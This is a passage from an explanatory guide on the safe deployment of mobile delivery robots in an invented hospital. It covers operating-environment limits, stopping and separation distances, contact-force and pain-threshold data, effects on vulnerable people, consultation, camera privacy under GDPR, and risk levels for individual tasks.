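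A car can drive out of its domain, for example when lane closures divert it from a motorway onto a minor road. The hospital delivery robot keeps to the same few corridors, so it is more likely to leave its domain because conditions in those corridors change.

### The specified, deployed and current environments

R15.08 uses a different term for a robot's operating conditions at each stage of its life. The specified operating environment consists of the conditions the manufacturer has written down. The deployed operating environment is the site where the integrator set up the robot, as the integrator documented it. The current operating environment is the site as it is today.

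The building may not match the manufacturer's conditions even on the first day. Workplace Material Handling & Safety's *The latest in robot safety standards* notes that robots often go into existing facilities, and that the integrator may then need a plan for the hazards the mismatch creates. If the manufacturer specified slopes of up to 1 in 20 and the hospital has a ramp of 1 in 12, the parties must deal with the difference before the robots start work. They can rebuild the ramp, route the robots around it or ask the manufacturer to assess the steeper slope.

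The published Part 2 of R15.08 covers the deployed environment, workstations and charging stations (Robotics & Automation News, 2023). Pratt (2022) quoted draft clauses on the deployed environment in *Introduction to Industrial Mobile Robot Safety* while interim chair of the committee, and the published wording may differ. In the draft, the integrator may add limits to the manufacturer's own and must document all of them. The integrator also divides the site into zones, states what the robots do in each, and sets out how people can safely occupy them. There must be enough space around the stations where robots dock, and the integrator reviews each task there so that nobody can be trapped or crushed. According to Pratt's slides, Part 1 allows a robot moving below 0.3 m/s to suspend the detection of people, so the plan should mark every place where the hospital's robots do this, which probably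 includes the charging bay in the basement.

After commissioning, the current environment comes to differ from the deployed one, usually through small changes. Someone moves a wireless access point, ward staff start parking spare beds in the corridor, or the cleaners change the floor polish. Pratt's draft requires the integrator to state the limits on later alterations, such as adding mirrors, reflective strips or glass doors, because these can cause safety sensors to work improperly.

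That clause only helps if it reaches the person who orders the door. An estates manager who replaces a solid ward door with a glass one, so that nurses can see who is behind it, has no reason to think about lasers. The invented hospital therefore asks on its building-work form whether the job affects a robot route. If it does, someone compares the job with the site description before work starts. The description has to stay correct for as long as the robot is in use, according to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, because the list of hazards depends on it.

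### A site description for the hospital

The table describes the six robots' route. All its figures are invented, and a real hospital would take real ones from the supplier's documents and its own measurements.

| Feature | Limit | Check before the start | What reveals a breach in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors and slopes | Dry floor; no slope steeper than 1 in 20; no step above 10 mm | Measure the slopes; test a loaded stop on each surface | The robot brakes more weakly than expected |
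| Doors | Powered; no unmarked glass; 20 cm clear on each side of the robot | Inspect every door, then compare the robot's scan with the floor plan | The door stays shut, or a building-work form reports a change |
| Lifts | Floor of the lift within 10 mm of the landing; no passengers | Measure at every landing, with the lift empty and loaded | The robot's scan before it boards |
| Lighting | At least 20 lux at floor level | Take light readings at two in the morning | A light sensor on the robot |
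| Wireless coverage | No gap longer than 5 s outside the lift | Carry a signal logger along the route with all doors closed | The robot misses messages from the control system |
| Traffic by hour | At most six people on any 20 m of corridor | Count people every hour for a week, weekend included | Frequent stops for people, or a call from the ward |
| Fire alarms | No deliveries during an alarm; no robot in a fire doorway or escape route | Run a drill with robots in the worst places | A direct signal from the alarm panel |

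The slope limit depends on how well the robot brakes. On a level floor, the robot needs 1.32 m to stop from full speed. Going down a slope of 1 in 20, gravity cancels about half of its braking (9.81 × 0.05 ≈ 0.49 m/s²) and the distance grows to about 2.0 m, assuming the brakes can't apply more force than they do on a level floor. On a slope of 1 in 12, as steep as many wheelchair ramps, it would need about 4.5 m. The hospital's one ramp has a slope of 1 in 20, so the hospital caps the robot's speed there at 0.6 m/s, which lets it stop within about 0.65 m.

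Several checks give misleading results if they are done at the wrong time. Light readings at noon are a poor guide to a ward that dims its corridor lights at ten in the evening, and a count of people on a Tuesday morning misses Sunday visitors. If the hospital checks the route only when the integrator is on site, it will mostly record conditions during office hours.

### How the robot detects that it has passed a limit

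Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons why a robot may keep running outside its operating domain. Conditions can change without warning, its sensors may miss the boundary or take too long to detect it, or its developers may have defined the boundary badly. One of their examples is a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow and has no clear rule for sleet. A limit such as "the corridor must not be busy" would cause the same problem in the hospital, so the table gives a number.

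Robots can't measure every limit directly. In another York example, a self-driving car can't measure whether rain exceeds the maximum for its operating domain, but it has a sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting at a lower intensity than the limit, so the car can use that setting as a substitute measurement that errs on the safe side. The hospital robots can't reliably count the people in a corridor, but they can count how often they have to stop for someone. The integrator can set a number of stops in five minutes above which the robots treat the corridor as too busy.

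Osborne and Hawkins advise monitoring the condition that causes the danger rather than the cause of that condition. A wet floor is dangerous because a robot loses grip on it, so the hospital robots check how quickly they actually slow down. The same check covers loss of grip from spilt soup, fresh polish and worn tyres.

A robot also needs a margin, because sensors are imprecise and take time to respond. If a drone is safe in steady winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20 km/h, its software might use a limit of 12 km/h. The margin also has to allow for delay, since a hospital robot that waits 5 s before treating its wireless connection as lost travels 6 m in that time.

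A robot can switch back and forth between two modes when conditions are near a threshold. The York office robot had a trigger at 11 lux, and fast-moving clouds could repeatedly move the light level above and below it. The remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning to normal than for leaving it. The hospital robots slow down below 20 lux and speed up again only after a minute above 25 lux. The 11 lux figure applies to the York robot and its cameras, so any other robot needs its own test.

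The integrator then examines the robot approaching a boundary, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case it asks whether detection could be early, late, false or missed, and whether the robot could hold on to the result for too long or too short a time. The last case is easy to overlook. If a nurse pushes a stalled robot into a side room and presses the restart button, the robot will be driving itself in a place that nobody has assessed. Hawkins and colleagues list this change, from manual control outside the domain to autonomous running outside it, as one that should never happen. To prevent it, a restart should work only after the robot has found its position and checked the limits again.

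### What the robot does next, and where it stops

The minimum risk strategy is the planned response when the robot is outside its operating domain. Often the best strategy is to return to the domain, as when an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep rises again. Where the robot can't undo the change, it may continue under tighter limits, which the York team calls a reduced operating domain. In their example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors uses its short-range ones to drive slowly to a safe place. When a corridor light fails, the hospital robots continue at 0.6 m/s. Osborne and Hawkins add a second monitor to check that the robot has slowed down. The developers must also decide what happens if it hasn't.

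Robots can also hand control to a person, but this takes longer than designers tend to hope. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 s to stabilise the steering of an automated car. A slow handover is less of a problem for a delivery robot because, unlike a car in motorway traffic, it can safely stand still, as long as it waits somewhere harmless.

Finding a place where a robot can stop without causing harm is difficult. In the York analysis of a robot that meets an object on its path, "stop and wait" is a possible obstruction hazard even when the robot has detected the object correctly. For example, a cart that stops in a fire doorway keeps the door from closing.

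How the robot should respond depends on what has failed. If it can still locate itself and its scanners work, it should drive to a waiting bay and stop there. With bays every 40 m along the corridor, it is never more than 20 m from one, which takes 17 s at full speed or 33 s at 0.6 m/s. If its scanners or localization have failed, it has to stop where it is, because driving without either is worse than blocking a corridor. Someone then has to push the 120 kg robot out of the way, which requires a brake release that works without battery power and people on every shift who know where to find it. The fire drill in the table should include a robot in this condition, because otherwise the drill tests only the easy case.

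A two-legged robot is dangerous even when it loses power. A July 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint quotes the safety engineer Michele Silva, who warns that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg). NEURA Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself rather than toppling outwards. Dexmate gives its robots a low centre of mass by putting the batteries and electronics in a wheeled base. Makers say they know of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, but few humanoids work alongside people yet, and those that Agility has placed at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. NEURA's description comes from its founder and the report gives no test results, so a deployer should ask for measurements of where the robot lands when it loses power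 in mid-step. Until the deployer has them, it should assume that the robot can fall in any direction and keep people at least the robot's height away.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

The main difficulty with the method is that someone has to think of the scenarios. Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open place such as a city street. Some scenarios inside the operating domain will therefore be missing from the list, and nobody will have assessed them or planned a response. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the description is complete and correct. In practice, one can honestly argue only that it is complete enough.

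They reply in part that wider reviews, simulation and comparison with field records can shrink the gap. A hospital can estimate how much of the gap remains. Suppose staff log 200 unusual events during a pilot, and 12 of them are of kinds that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, then gives a chance of about 12 in 200, or 6%, that the next unusual event will be of a new kind. The estimate holds only while the site stays the same, and it does not show how harmful the new event might be.

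The other part is to design the robot to cope with events its makers did not foresee. This is practical because many unforeseen events lead to a small number of failures. An object might go undetected because of its colour, its shape or the angle of the sun, but the failure is the same. Developers can guard against it by using sensors that work on different principles. Two identical scanners are much less useful, since both would miss the same glass door.

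Suppose nobody has listed the possibility that a patient might sit on the robot. With a 70 kg rider, the same brakes slow it at only 0.63 m/s², and it needs 1.74 m to stop instead of 1.32 m. The monitor that compares actual with expected braking would detect the weaker braking the first time the robot slowed down, and the robot could then stop and call for help without any rule about riders.

The approach fails when the harm does not show up in anything the robot measures. For example, a patient might follow a robot out through the locked door of a dementia ward and end up alone by the lifts, even though the floor is dry, the light is good and the robot keeps its distance. More sensors of the same kinds would not help, because the robot has made no error about its surroundings. A nurse on that ward would probably think of this scenario within minutes, while an engineer reviewing the floor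 plan might never think of it. For a hospital, who reviews the scenarios therefore matters at least as much as how robust the robot is.

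## Who will be near the robot?

The invented hospital's site description allows at most six people on any 20 m of corridor, counting a porter who works with the robots every day the same as a patient who has never seen one. Hawkins and colleagues list adults and children separately in their shuttle-bus model because the difference affects how safely the bus can operate. Dividing the people in a hospital corridor by the same criterion gives more than two groups.

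### What people know, what they can do, and whether they chose to be there

A planner can sort people by what they know about the robot, what they can do when it approaches, and whether they chose to be near it. Their knowledge determines whether the hospital can rely on training and instructions. Their abilities include seeing and hearing the robot, stepping aside and finding its stop button. Whether they chose to be there affects how much inconvenience the hospital can fairly ask them to accept. A porter is paid to work alongside the robots and can complain to a manager, but a patient on a locked ward is not paid, has no manager to complain to and cannot leave.

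| Group | What they know | What they can do | Did they choose it? | What the planner should assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained porters and nurses | How the robot moves and how to stop it | Step aside and help, unless they are pushing a bed or running to an emergency | Through their job | They can free a stuck robot, but not at any moment |
| Agency nurses, cleaners, visiting doctors | Little or nothing | Step aside | Through their job | They will block its path or press the wrong button |
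| Visitors | What a notice or a nurse has told them | Usually step aside, though they may be upset or on the phone | They chose the visit, not the robot | They will not have read the notice |
| Children | Nothing | Run, chase, climb | No | They may come from any side, fast |
| Users of wheelchairs and walking frames | Varies | Rarely sidestep; some cannot reverse in a corridor | Patients did not | The robot must give way and leave enough width |
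| Blind and partially sighted people | Varies | Hear the robot if it makes a sound | Patients did not | It must never park against the handrail |
| People with dementia | May forget it between meetings | Follow it, hold on to it, or stand still | No, and they cannot easily leave | Warnings and instructions will not work |

People move between these groups within minutes. A trained nurse pushing a bed may not see a low cart in front of it, and a nurse running to a cardiac arrest will not look for one. The planner therefore has to list what people are doing as well as who they are. Staff with duties involving the robot need more than the training in the table, and their workload matters too.

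The groups become useful when someone applies them to events. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a situation, the relevant state of the surroundings and a decision by the robot. For example, a robot comes up behind someone using a walking frame in a corridor and decides to overtake. A reviewer will probably accept that decision if the scenario says only that a person is walking, but if it mentions the walking frame, the reviewer has reason to ask how much room the person needs to turn round.

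### How far the robot travels before it stops

The stopping distance has two parts. While the robot reacts, it keeps its speed *v* for the reaction time *t* and covers *v·t*. It then brakes at a constant rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers another *v²*/2*a*. The sum is

*v·t* + *v²*/2*a*.

For the invented robot at 1.2 m/s, this gives a stopping distance of 1.32 m and a stopping time of 1.7 s. If its scanners reliably detect people at that distance, the robot will stop before it touches anyone who is standing still. Someone walking towards it will meet it sooner, possibly while it is still moving.

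### Keeping people at a distance

Engineers who let industrial robot arms work near people use a larger figure, the protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop, so that it is stationary before the person can reach it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out the sum as it stood in ISO/TS 15066, an earlier technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people:

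*S* = *S*h + *S*r + *S*s + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

*S*h is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. *S*r and *S*s are the robot's reaction and braking distances. *C* allows for a hand or foot that reaches past the detection boundary before the sensor responds, and the two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved these formulas into its Annex L and made them binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

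According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 sets a person's speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. The table uses the walking speed for the hospital robot and leaves out the margins.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person travels | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 1.7 s | 1.32 m | 2.72 m | 4.0 m |
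| 0.6 m/s | 1.1 s | 0.48 m | 1.76 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.38 m | 1.60 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.20 m | 1.28 m | 1.5 m |

At full speed, the person's walking accounts for two thirds of the distance. Better brakes reduce both parts of the distance, because the robot travels less far and the person has less time to approach. If the robot could brake at 2 m/s², the distance would shrink from 4.0 m to 2.7 m.

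Both the margin and the assumed walking speed are matters of judgement. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a minimum distance of 0.25 m for a robot arm, which would bring the hospital's separation distance from 4.0 m to about 4.3 m. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes a test with another arm in which the researchers assumed that people approach at only 0.8 m/s, because the working space was small. Halving the assumed speed would cut the hospital's 4.0 m to 2.7 m without making anyone safer. A supplier who quotes a separation distance should therefore also state the walking speed used to calculate it.

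People passing a robot in a hospital corridor 2.4 m wide cannot stay 4 m away from it. Parma and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the highest permitted speed at a given distance. Without margins, the hospital robot could travel at 0.87 m/s when a person is 3 m away and at 0.51 m/s at 2 m. Within 0.8 m it would have to stand still, because the person could cover that distance before the robot began to brake. A robot that followed the rule would stop for anyone approaching, let them pass, and move off again as they walked away.

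This slows the robot. Parma and colleagues ran the standard rule on a simulated arm for 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements. The arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. One of their controllers, which uses the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and arm, finished 994 laps, but it strayed further from the planned path than their other controller. In a corridor, swerving is probably worse than waiting, because the cart may swerve into somebody else.

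The hospital does not have to follow Annex L on its wards, because ISO (2025) does not cover places open to the public. The formula is still a good way to check the speed limits for each part of the route. In the basement, where porters are trained and the corridor is straight, the robots can run at 1.2 m/s. On the wards, 0.5 m/s is easier to justify, and wherever people come closer than about 2 m, the hospital should state what protects them other than distance.

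### A running child and a falling patient

The separation formula applies to a person who walks upright and straight towards the robot at no more than 1.6 m/s, in full view of its sensors. A child running at 3 m/s covers 5.1 m in the 1.7 s the robot needs to stop, so the separation would have to be 6.4 m. Few hospital corridors allow the robot to see that far in every direction.

Blind corners are worse because the robot and the child may not see each other until they are 2 m apart. Closing at 4.2 m/s, they then collide after 0.48 s, before the robot has begun to brake. If the robot slows to 0.3 m/s, it adds little to the impact, but the child will still run into it. To remove the cause, the hospital can have the robots halt before each blind corner and creep round it, or it can stop deliveries to that ward during visiting hours.

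When a person falls, their head and hands can land a body's length from where their feet were. A robot whose scanner measured 1.5 m to a patient's ankles may have the patient's arm in front of its wheels a second later. If the scanner covers only a single horizontal plane above the floor, it may not detect the arm, and the robot could register the corridor as clear and drive on. A simple precaution is to program the robot to treat anyone who disappears from view without walking away as having fallen, and to stay still until a member of staff releases it.

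Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if somebody runs into it while it stands still. The robot can do little at that moment, but a designer can make it stable and easy to see, with rounded edges and no protruding handles.

### Limits on contact

ISO 10218-2 also includes power and force limiting, a method that allows contact but limits how hard it may be. The standard distinguishes clamping, in which the robot presses a body part against something, from a brief impact, after which the body part can move away. Zanella and colleagues explain how an engineer turns a force limit into a speed limit.

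1. Treat the robot as a mass *m*R and the struck part of the body as a mass *m*H, with the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.
2. When the robot hits a person at rest at speed *v*, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is *m*R*v*/(*m*R + *m*H).
3. The energy that has gone into the spring is ½*μv²*, where *μ* = *m*R*m*H/(*m*R + *m*H).
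4. A spring that pushes with force *F* holds energy *F²*/2*k*. Setting the two equal at the highest allowed force gives the highest allowed speed, *v*max = *F*max/√(*μk*).

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot strikes a part of the trunk with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, and that the limit for a brief impact is 250 N. Then *μ* is 30 kg and the highest speed within the limit is 0.29 m/s. At 1.2 m/s the force would be about 1,040 N, about four times the limit.

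Clamping is much more dangerous. If a patient stands with their back to a wall, the body can't move away and *μ* rises to the full 120 kg. The limit also falls, because the ISO/TS 15066 values for contacts shorter than 0.5 s are at least twice those for sustained pressure. With 125 N as the limit, the highest speed drops to 0.07 m/s, without counting any further push from the motors. A planner should therefore look for places where a person cannot step back, such as the inside of a lift, a door frame or the gap beside a parked bed. Someone in a wheelchair with the brakes on can't move away anywhere.

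Adding a soft bumper with a stiffness of 2 N/mm raises the permitted speed in the first example from 0.29 to 1.06 m/s, provided the bumper can compress by 12.5 cm before it bottoms out. In the clamping example, the permitted speed rises from 0.07 to 0.27 m/s. The supplier should be able to say how far the bumper on its robot compresses and at what force.

These calculations are only as reliable as their inputs. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that, in general, such guarantees depend on the contact and injury models behind them. It defines safety as keeping physical risk within limits that suit both the task and the user. People on a dementia ward are very different from the people whose responses were used to set the force limits.

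### Whose pain set the limits

Many of the limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, published by Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), describes 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A machine pressed on 29 points of the body with slowly increasing force. A jig held each point rigidly in place (DGUV, *Pain threshold map*), and the volunteers pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt (DGUV, *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)*, 2015).

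The volunteers' pain thresholds varied widely. At the pad of the index finger the median was 58 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 N or less and another tenth only at 102 N or more. Men and metal workers tolerated more force, and most of the variation was between individuals. Any force limit within this range will be painful for some people unless it is near the bottom.

For healthy adults, the thresholds are also cautious because pain usually comes well before injury. The researchers counted 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping at the tested points in healthy people, but warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Age made little difference, but the oldest volunteer was 66, and most patients on a dementia ward are older.

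The pain limits have three gaps that matter for that ward. Patients with thin skin or on blood thinners may be injured before they feel pain. Patients with advanced dementia, or with nerve damage from diabetes, may not feel or report pain. The study also measured slow pressure on a fixed body, so it gives little evidence of whether a push will make a frail person fall. By the same momentum calculation as above, a 120 kg robot that hits a standing 60 kg person at 1.2 m/s leaves both moving at about 0.8 m/s. A fit adult can recover with a quick step, but a patient with a walking frame may fall and break a hip, even if the force stayed below every pain limit.

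The standards committees know of some of these weaknesses. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that tests volunteers with pendulums and presses, marked some values in ISO/TS 15066 as verified on people and others as unverified figures from the literature. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the pressure limits from the Mainz study apply only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body, so they don't cover a blunt cart that bumps into someone. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the limits unchanged. Hartmann and colleagues add that the limits are in an annex that is only informative, although the new edition requires a separate assessment of contact with the head and face.

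### Crash tests with a child dummy

Children weigh less than adults, and the front of a cart may be level with their chest or head. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s. They estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk was a broken shin, at 33%. Both also risked severe head injury from falling to the ground afterwards.

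Their tests and simulations put the risk of impact injury below 5% when the difference in speed is under 1.5 m/s. The hospital robot, at 1.2 m/s, stays under that speed difference if it hits a child who is standing still, but exceeds it if the child is walking towards it at even 0.5 m/s. A 5% risk per collision is also far too high for a machine that passes patients all day, so 1.5 m/s is better treated as an upper limit for robots near children than as a target. The tests also don't show what would happen to an 85-year-old, since the dummies represented an adult and a child.

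*Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to the case of a pinned child. Researchers drove a 200 kg mobile robot at 2 and 6 km/h (0.56 and 1.7 m/s) into a child dummy fixed to a wall and assessed head and neck injuries. The robot could not sense contact, so it resembles a delivery robot whose bumper has failed. Researchers disagree on how to score such impacts. The paper cites a study that found the car industry's Head Injury Criterion badly suited to injuries from robots and proposed using contact force instead, as a proxy for broken bones.

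The evidence supports keeping robots slow and at a distance from people as the main protection on the wards, with contact limits as a backup. No published figure justifies letting a robot routinely touch frail patients.

### Harm without contact

A robot can hurt people without touching them, by blocking their way. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a main road when a delivery robot stopped on the dropped kerb at the far side. By her account, it blocked her only way off the road as the traffic lights were about to change. The robot had behaved correctly in terms of collision avoidance, because it had stopped for a person in its path. The university paused its trial of the robots.

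The Chicago petition also lists cases of robots obstructing wheelchairs. Reports of this kind show how the harm occurs but not how often. They also show why a planner has to ask who cannot go round a stationary robot. Someone on foot can usually step off the kerb to get past, but a wheelchair user may need the strip of ground where the robot is standing. A blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there until their cane or knee hits it.

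The same thing can happen indoors. Suppose a corridor in the invented hospital is 2.0 m wide and a bed takes up 1.0 m of it. If a robot 0.6 m wide stops beside the bed, the remaining 0.4 m is too narrow for anyone with a wheelchair or walking frame. Before the robots arrive, staff can walk the route with a wheelchair user and mark each place where this would happen. At those places the robot should wait at the wide end until the corridor is empty. A quiet sound from a moving robot helps people who cannot see it, but ward staff need to agree on the volume at night.

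### Robots among residents in aged care

Care homes bring most of these groups together in one corridor. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) calls such homes "extreme" environments for robots. Walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands fill the corridors, furniture is often moved, staff rotate, and many residents have impaired sight, hearing or memory. The paper recommends short prompts and a few simple, repeated cues over complex dialogue.

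The review places delivery robots among those that "typically have limited interactions with patients and pose minimal safety risks". That is true of the delivery task, since a resident doesn't need to operate a cart that brings medicine to a nurse. It is less convincing for the journey, because the cart shares the corridor with whoever is there, and the same review lists trip and collision risks from equipment standing in the corridor. A hospital should not treat a robot as low-risk merely because patients have no reason to use it.

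The review proposes measuring false alarms per day, the time a robot takes to recover from a fault, and staff workload. These measures would also be sensible on the invented hospital's wards, but they would not show that a resident stays in her room because the robot frightens her.

### Consultation before the routes are fixed

The hospital should consult staff, patients and relatives before it signs for lift controls and door permissions, while they can still influence the plan. It also helps to show them a moving robot. In *Responsible Service Robots*, van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) describe three workshops they held in Brussels in October 2024. Of the 40 participants, half were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities. When the participants saw prototypes, they found quick movements unpredictable and distrusted the robots as a result. They also questioned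 robots that copy people or animals for no practical reason, although some found a humanlike design easier to relate to.

Such workshops are good at finding worries but don't reliably measure how common they are. The Brussels participants had all agreed to come, and the breakdown by profession doesn't show how many used a wheelchair or cared for a relative with dementia. Participants also raised crowds and vandalism, which van der Schoor and colleagues say do not appear in ISO 13482:2014, so meeting standards does not replace consultation.

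The groups also want different things. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that clinicians may ask for detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and that staff may value saved time while families put human contact first. In the invented hospital, the porters may fear losing their jobs, a concern that also came up repeatedly in Brussels. A single meeting for everyone will mostly bring out the views of people who are used to meetings, so the hospital should also talk to night staff on the night shift and to patients on the ward.

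Patients with advanced dementia may not be able to discuss a plan. Relatives can speak for them in part, and the patients' own behaviour is also evidence of how they feel about the robot. During a trial in which a nurse walks beside the robot, staff can note which patients turn back, hide, push it or follow it. If a patient becomes distressed each time the robot comes near, the hospital should treat that as an objection.

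Objections can change quite a lot of the plan:

- The hours. Meals can arrive by robot before visiting time, and porters can take over while children are on the ward.
- The speed and the sound, within the limits of the robot.
- Where the load changes hands. If patients on the dementia ward are frightened, the robots can stop at its door, at the price of more walking for nurses.
- The sensors, if the supplier offers a version without a camera or microphone.
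- Whether the robots run on a ward at all.

The hospital cannot give up the emergency stop or the scanners that detect people, and it should say so at the start. Afterwards, it should tell people which objections it acted on and why it rejected the others.

### Notice, cameras and microphones

Notice means telling people that the robot is there and what it records. It is different from consent, because a visitor who reads a sign by the lift still has to use the corridor. Each robot carries a name and telephone number, and signs at the entrances to the route should state whether the robots have cameras or microphones and who can answer questions. Some patients on the dementia ward cannot remember the signs, so staff there have to introduce the robot in person, repeatedly.

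Participants in Brussels worried about "being watched". Van der Schoor and colleagues warn that service robots with cameras can become an unintended surveillance system, and humanlike behaviour may encourage people to tell a robot things without understanding that it stores them. On a ward, a camera used to detect obstacles also films patients in nightclothes, and a microphone may pick up a diagnosis.

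The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to assess any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people before that processing begins. National data protection authorities have agreed on nine signs of high risk, and say that processing with two of them will usually need an assessment. Using cameras on a dementia ward has at least two, because it involves vulnerable people and new technology, and it probably involves sensitive data as well. The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, estimate the risks to people, and set out measures to address them. Where appropriate, the hospital must also seek the views of those affected or their representatives. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before the processing begins.

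The question of necessity does most of the work. For each sensor, the hospital asks which task would fail without it:

- A laser scanner measures distances at about ankle height. The robots need it, and it seldom identifies anyone.
- A camera may be necessary to find lift doors or objects that the scanner misses. The robot can process the images on board and discard them, and a blurred picture is enough if the supplier needs to examine a fault.
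- A microphone serves no purpose in carrying linen. The hospital should have it removed, since staff cannot see whether software has switched it off.
- Live video for a remote operator is the hardest to justify, because someone outside the ward can watch patients. If the hospital needs it to free stuck robots, it can restrict the connection to those moments and have a light on the robot show that somebody is watching.

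Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend similar measures for care homes, including processing data on the device, storing summaries instead of raw recordings, keeping data only briefly, and using visible signs to show what a robot senses and who can see the data. These measures are easier to agree on before purchase, since many suppliers use recordings from customers' sites to improve their software. The contract should state whether the supplier may use pictures from the wards this way.

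Consent is rarely a workable legal basis for filming people in a hospital corridor. Visitors cannot freely refuse if the only way to their relative runs past the robot, and some patients lack the capacity to agree. Hospitals more often rely on their public task or legitimate interests. People can then object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the hospital must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If the robot cannot film the corridor without filming a patient who objects, a single well-founded objection can force the hospital to switch off the cameras there, send a porter instead, or choose a robot that doesn't need cameras.

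## Which tasks may the robot do?

The hospital can add a task to the robots' list if the manufacturer designed the robot for it and the people along the route stay acceptably safe while the robot does it. To judge safety, the hospital needs a way to compare tasks and reject some.

### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The Machinery Regulation defines intended use as use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside those instructions that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer has to take both into account. For example, it should expect a porter to overload the cart, but it need not plan for a patient taking a scanner apart.

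Overloading the robot lengthens its stopping distance. Suppose the invented cart weighs 80 kg empty and may carry 40 kg. Its brakes slow the full 120 kg at 1 m/s², which takes a force of 120 N. If a porter packs in wet linen until the total reaches 150 kg, the same force slows it at only 0.8 m/s², and the stopping distance from full speed grows from 1.32 m to 1.5 m. A weight sensor that keeps an overloaded cart from starting would prevent this, though a "40 kg" label on the lid probably would not.

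Ward staff can predict misuse that the manufacturer may never hear of. They will put coats and specimen trays on the lid. A patient may use the cart as a walking frame, and a visitor may sit a toddler on it for a photograph. If the medicine compartment takes half a minute to unlock, somebody will eventually put a box of tablets in with the linen. The hospital should collect such cases from its staff and ask the supplier what the robot would do in each one.

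Firms further up the supply chain also restrict use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for an AI model that plans tasks for robots, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare. Moving linen through a basement might count as logistics, but that is harder to argue for delivering medicine to a ward. The hospital should therefore ask which AI models its robots run and whether the models' terms allow the planned tasks.

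### Three hospital tasks compared

A task-based risk assessment goes through a task step by step. For each hazard, the assessor asks how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Designers of safety controls often grade the answers with the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of control systems. It has two grades for each question, and the eight combinations lead to five levels, from a to e. For a serious injury they work out as follows:

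- seldom exposed and able to avoid it: c
- seldom exposed but unable to avoid it, or often exposed but able to avoid it: d
- often exposed and unable to avoid it: e

Each level limits how often a safety function, such as a scanner-triggered stop, may fail dangerously. Level c allows fewer than three such failures per million hours of running, level d fewer than one per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million hours.

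The invented hospital counts exposure as frequent if somebody is within the robot's reach for more than a twentieth of its running time.

| Task | Worst likely injury | Exposure | Avoidance | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linen to a basement store room | A porter pinned against the shelves | Seldom: 30 s in a 20-minute trip | Usually possible; the porter knows the robot | c |
| Sealed medicine to a ward | A patient knocked over, with a broken hip | Seldom: three people, 5 s each, in 15 minutes | Hardly possible with dementia or a walking frame | d |
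| Meals to the bedside | A broken hip, or a scald from soup | Frequent: a minute at each of 24 beds in a 40-minute round | Hardly possible from a bed or chair | e |

If the six robots each run 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs 36,000 hours. If their stop functions only just met level c, the fleet would have a dangerous failure about once in nine years. The interval would be about 28 years if they only just met level d, and about 280 years for level e. A failure injures someone only if a person is in the way when it happens.

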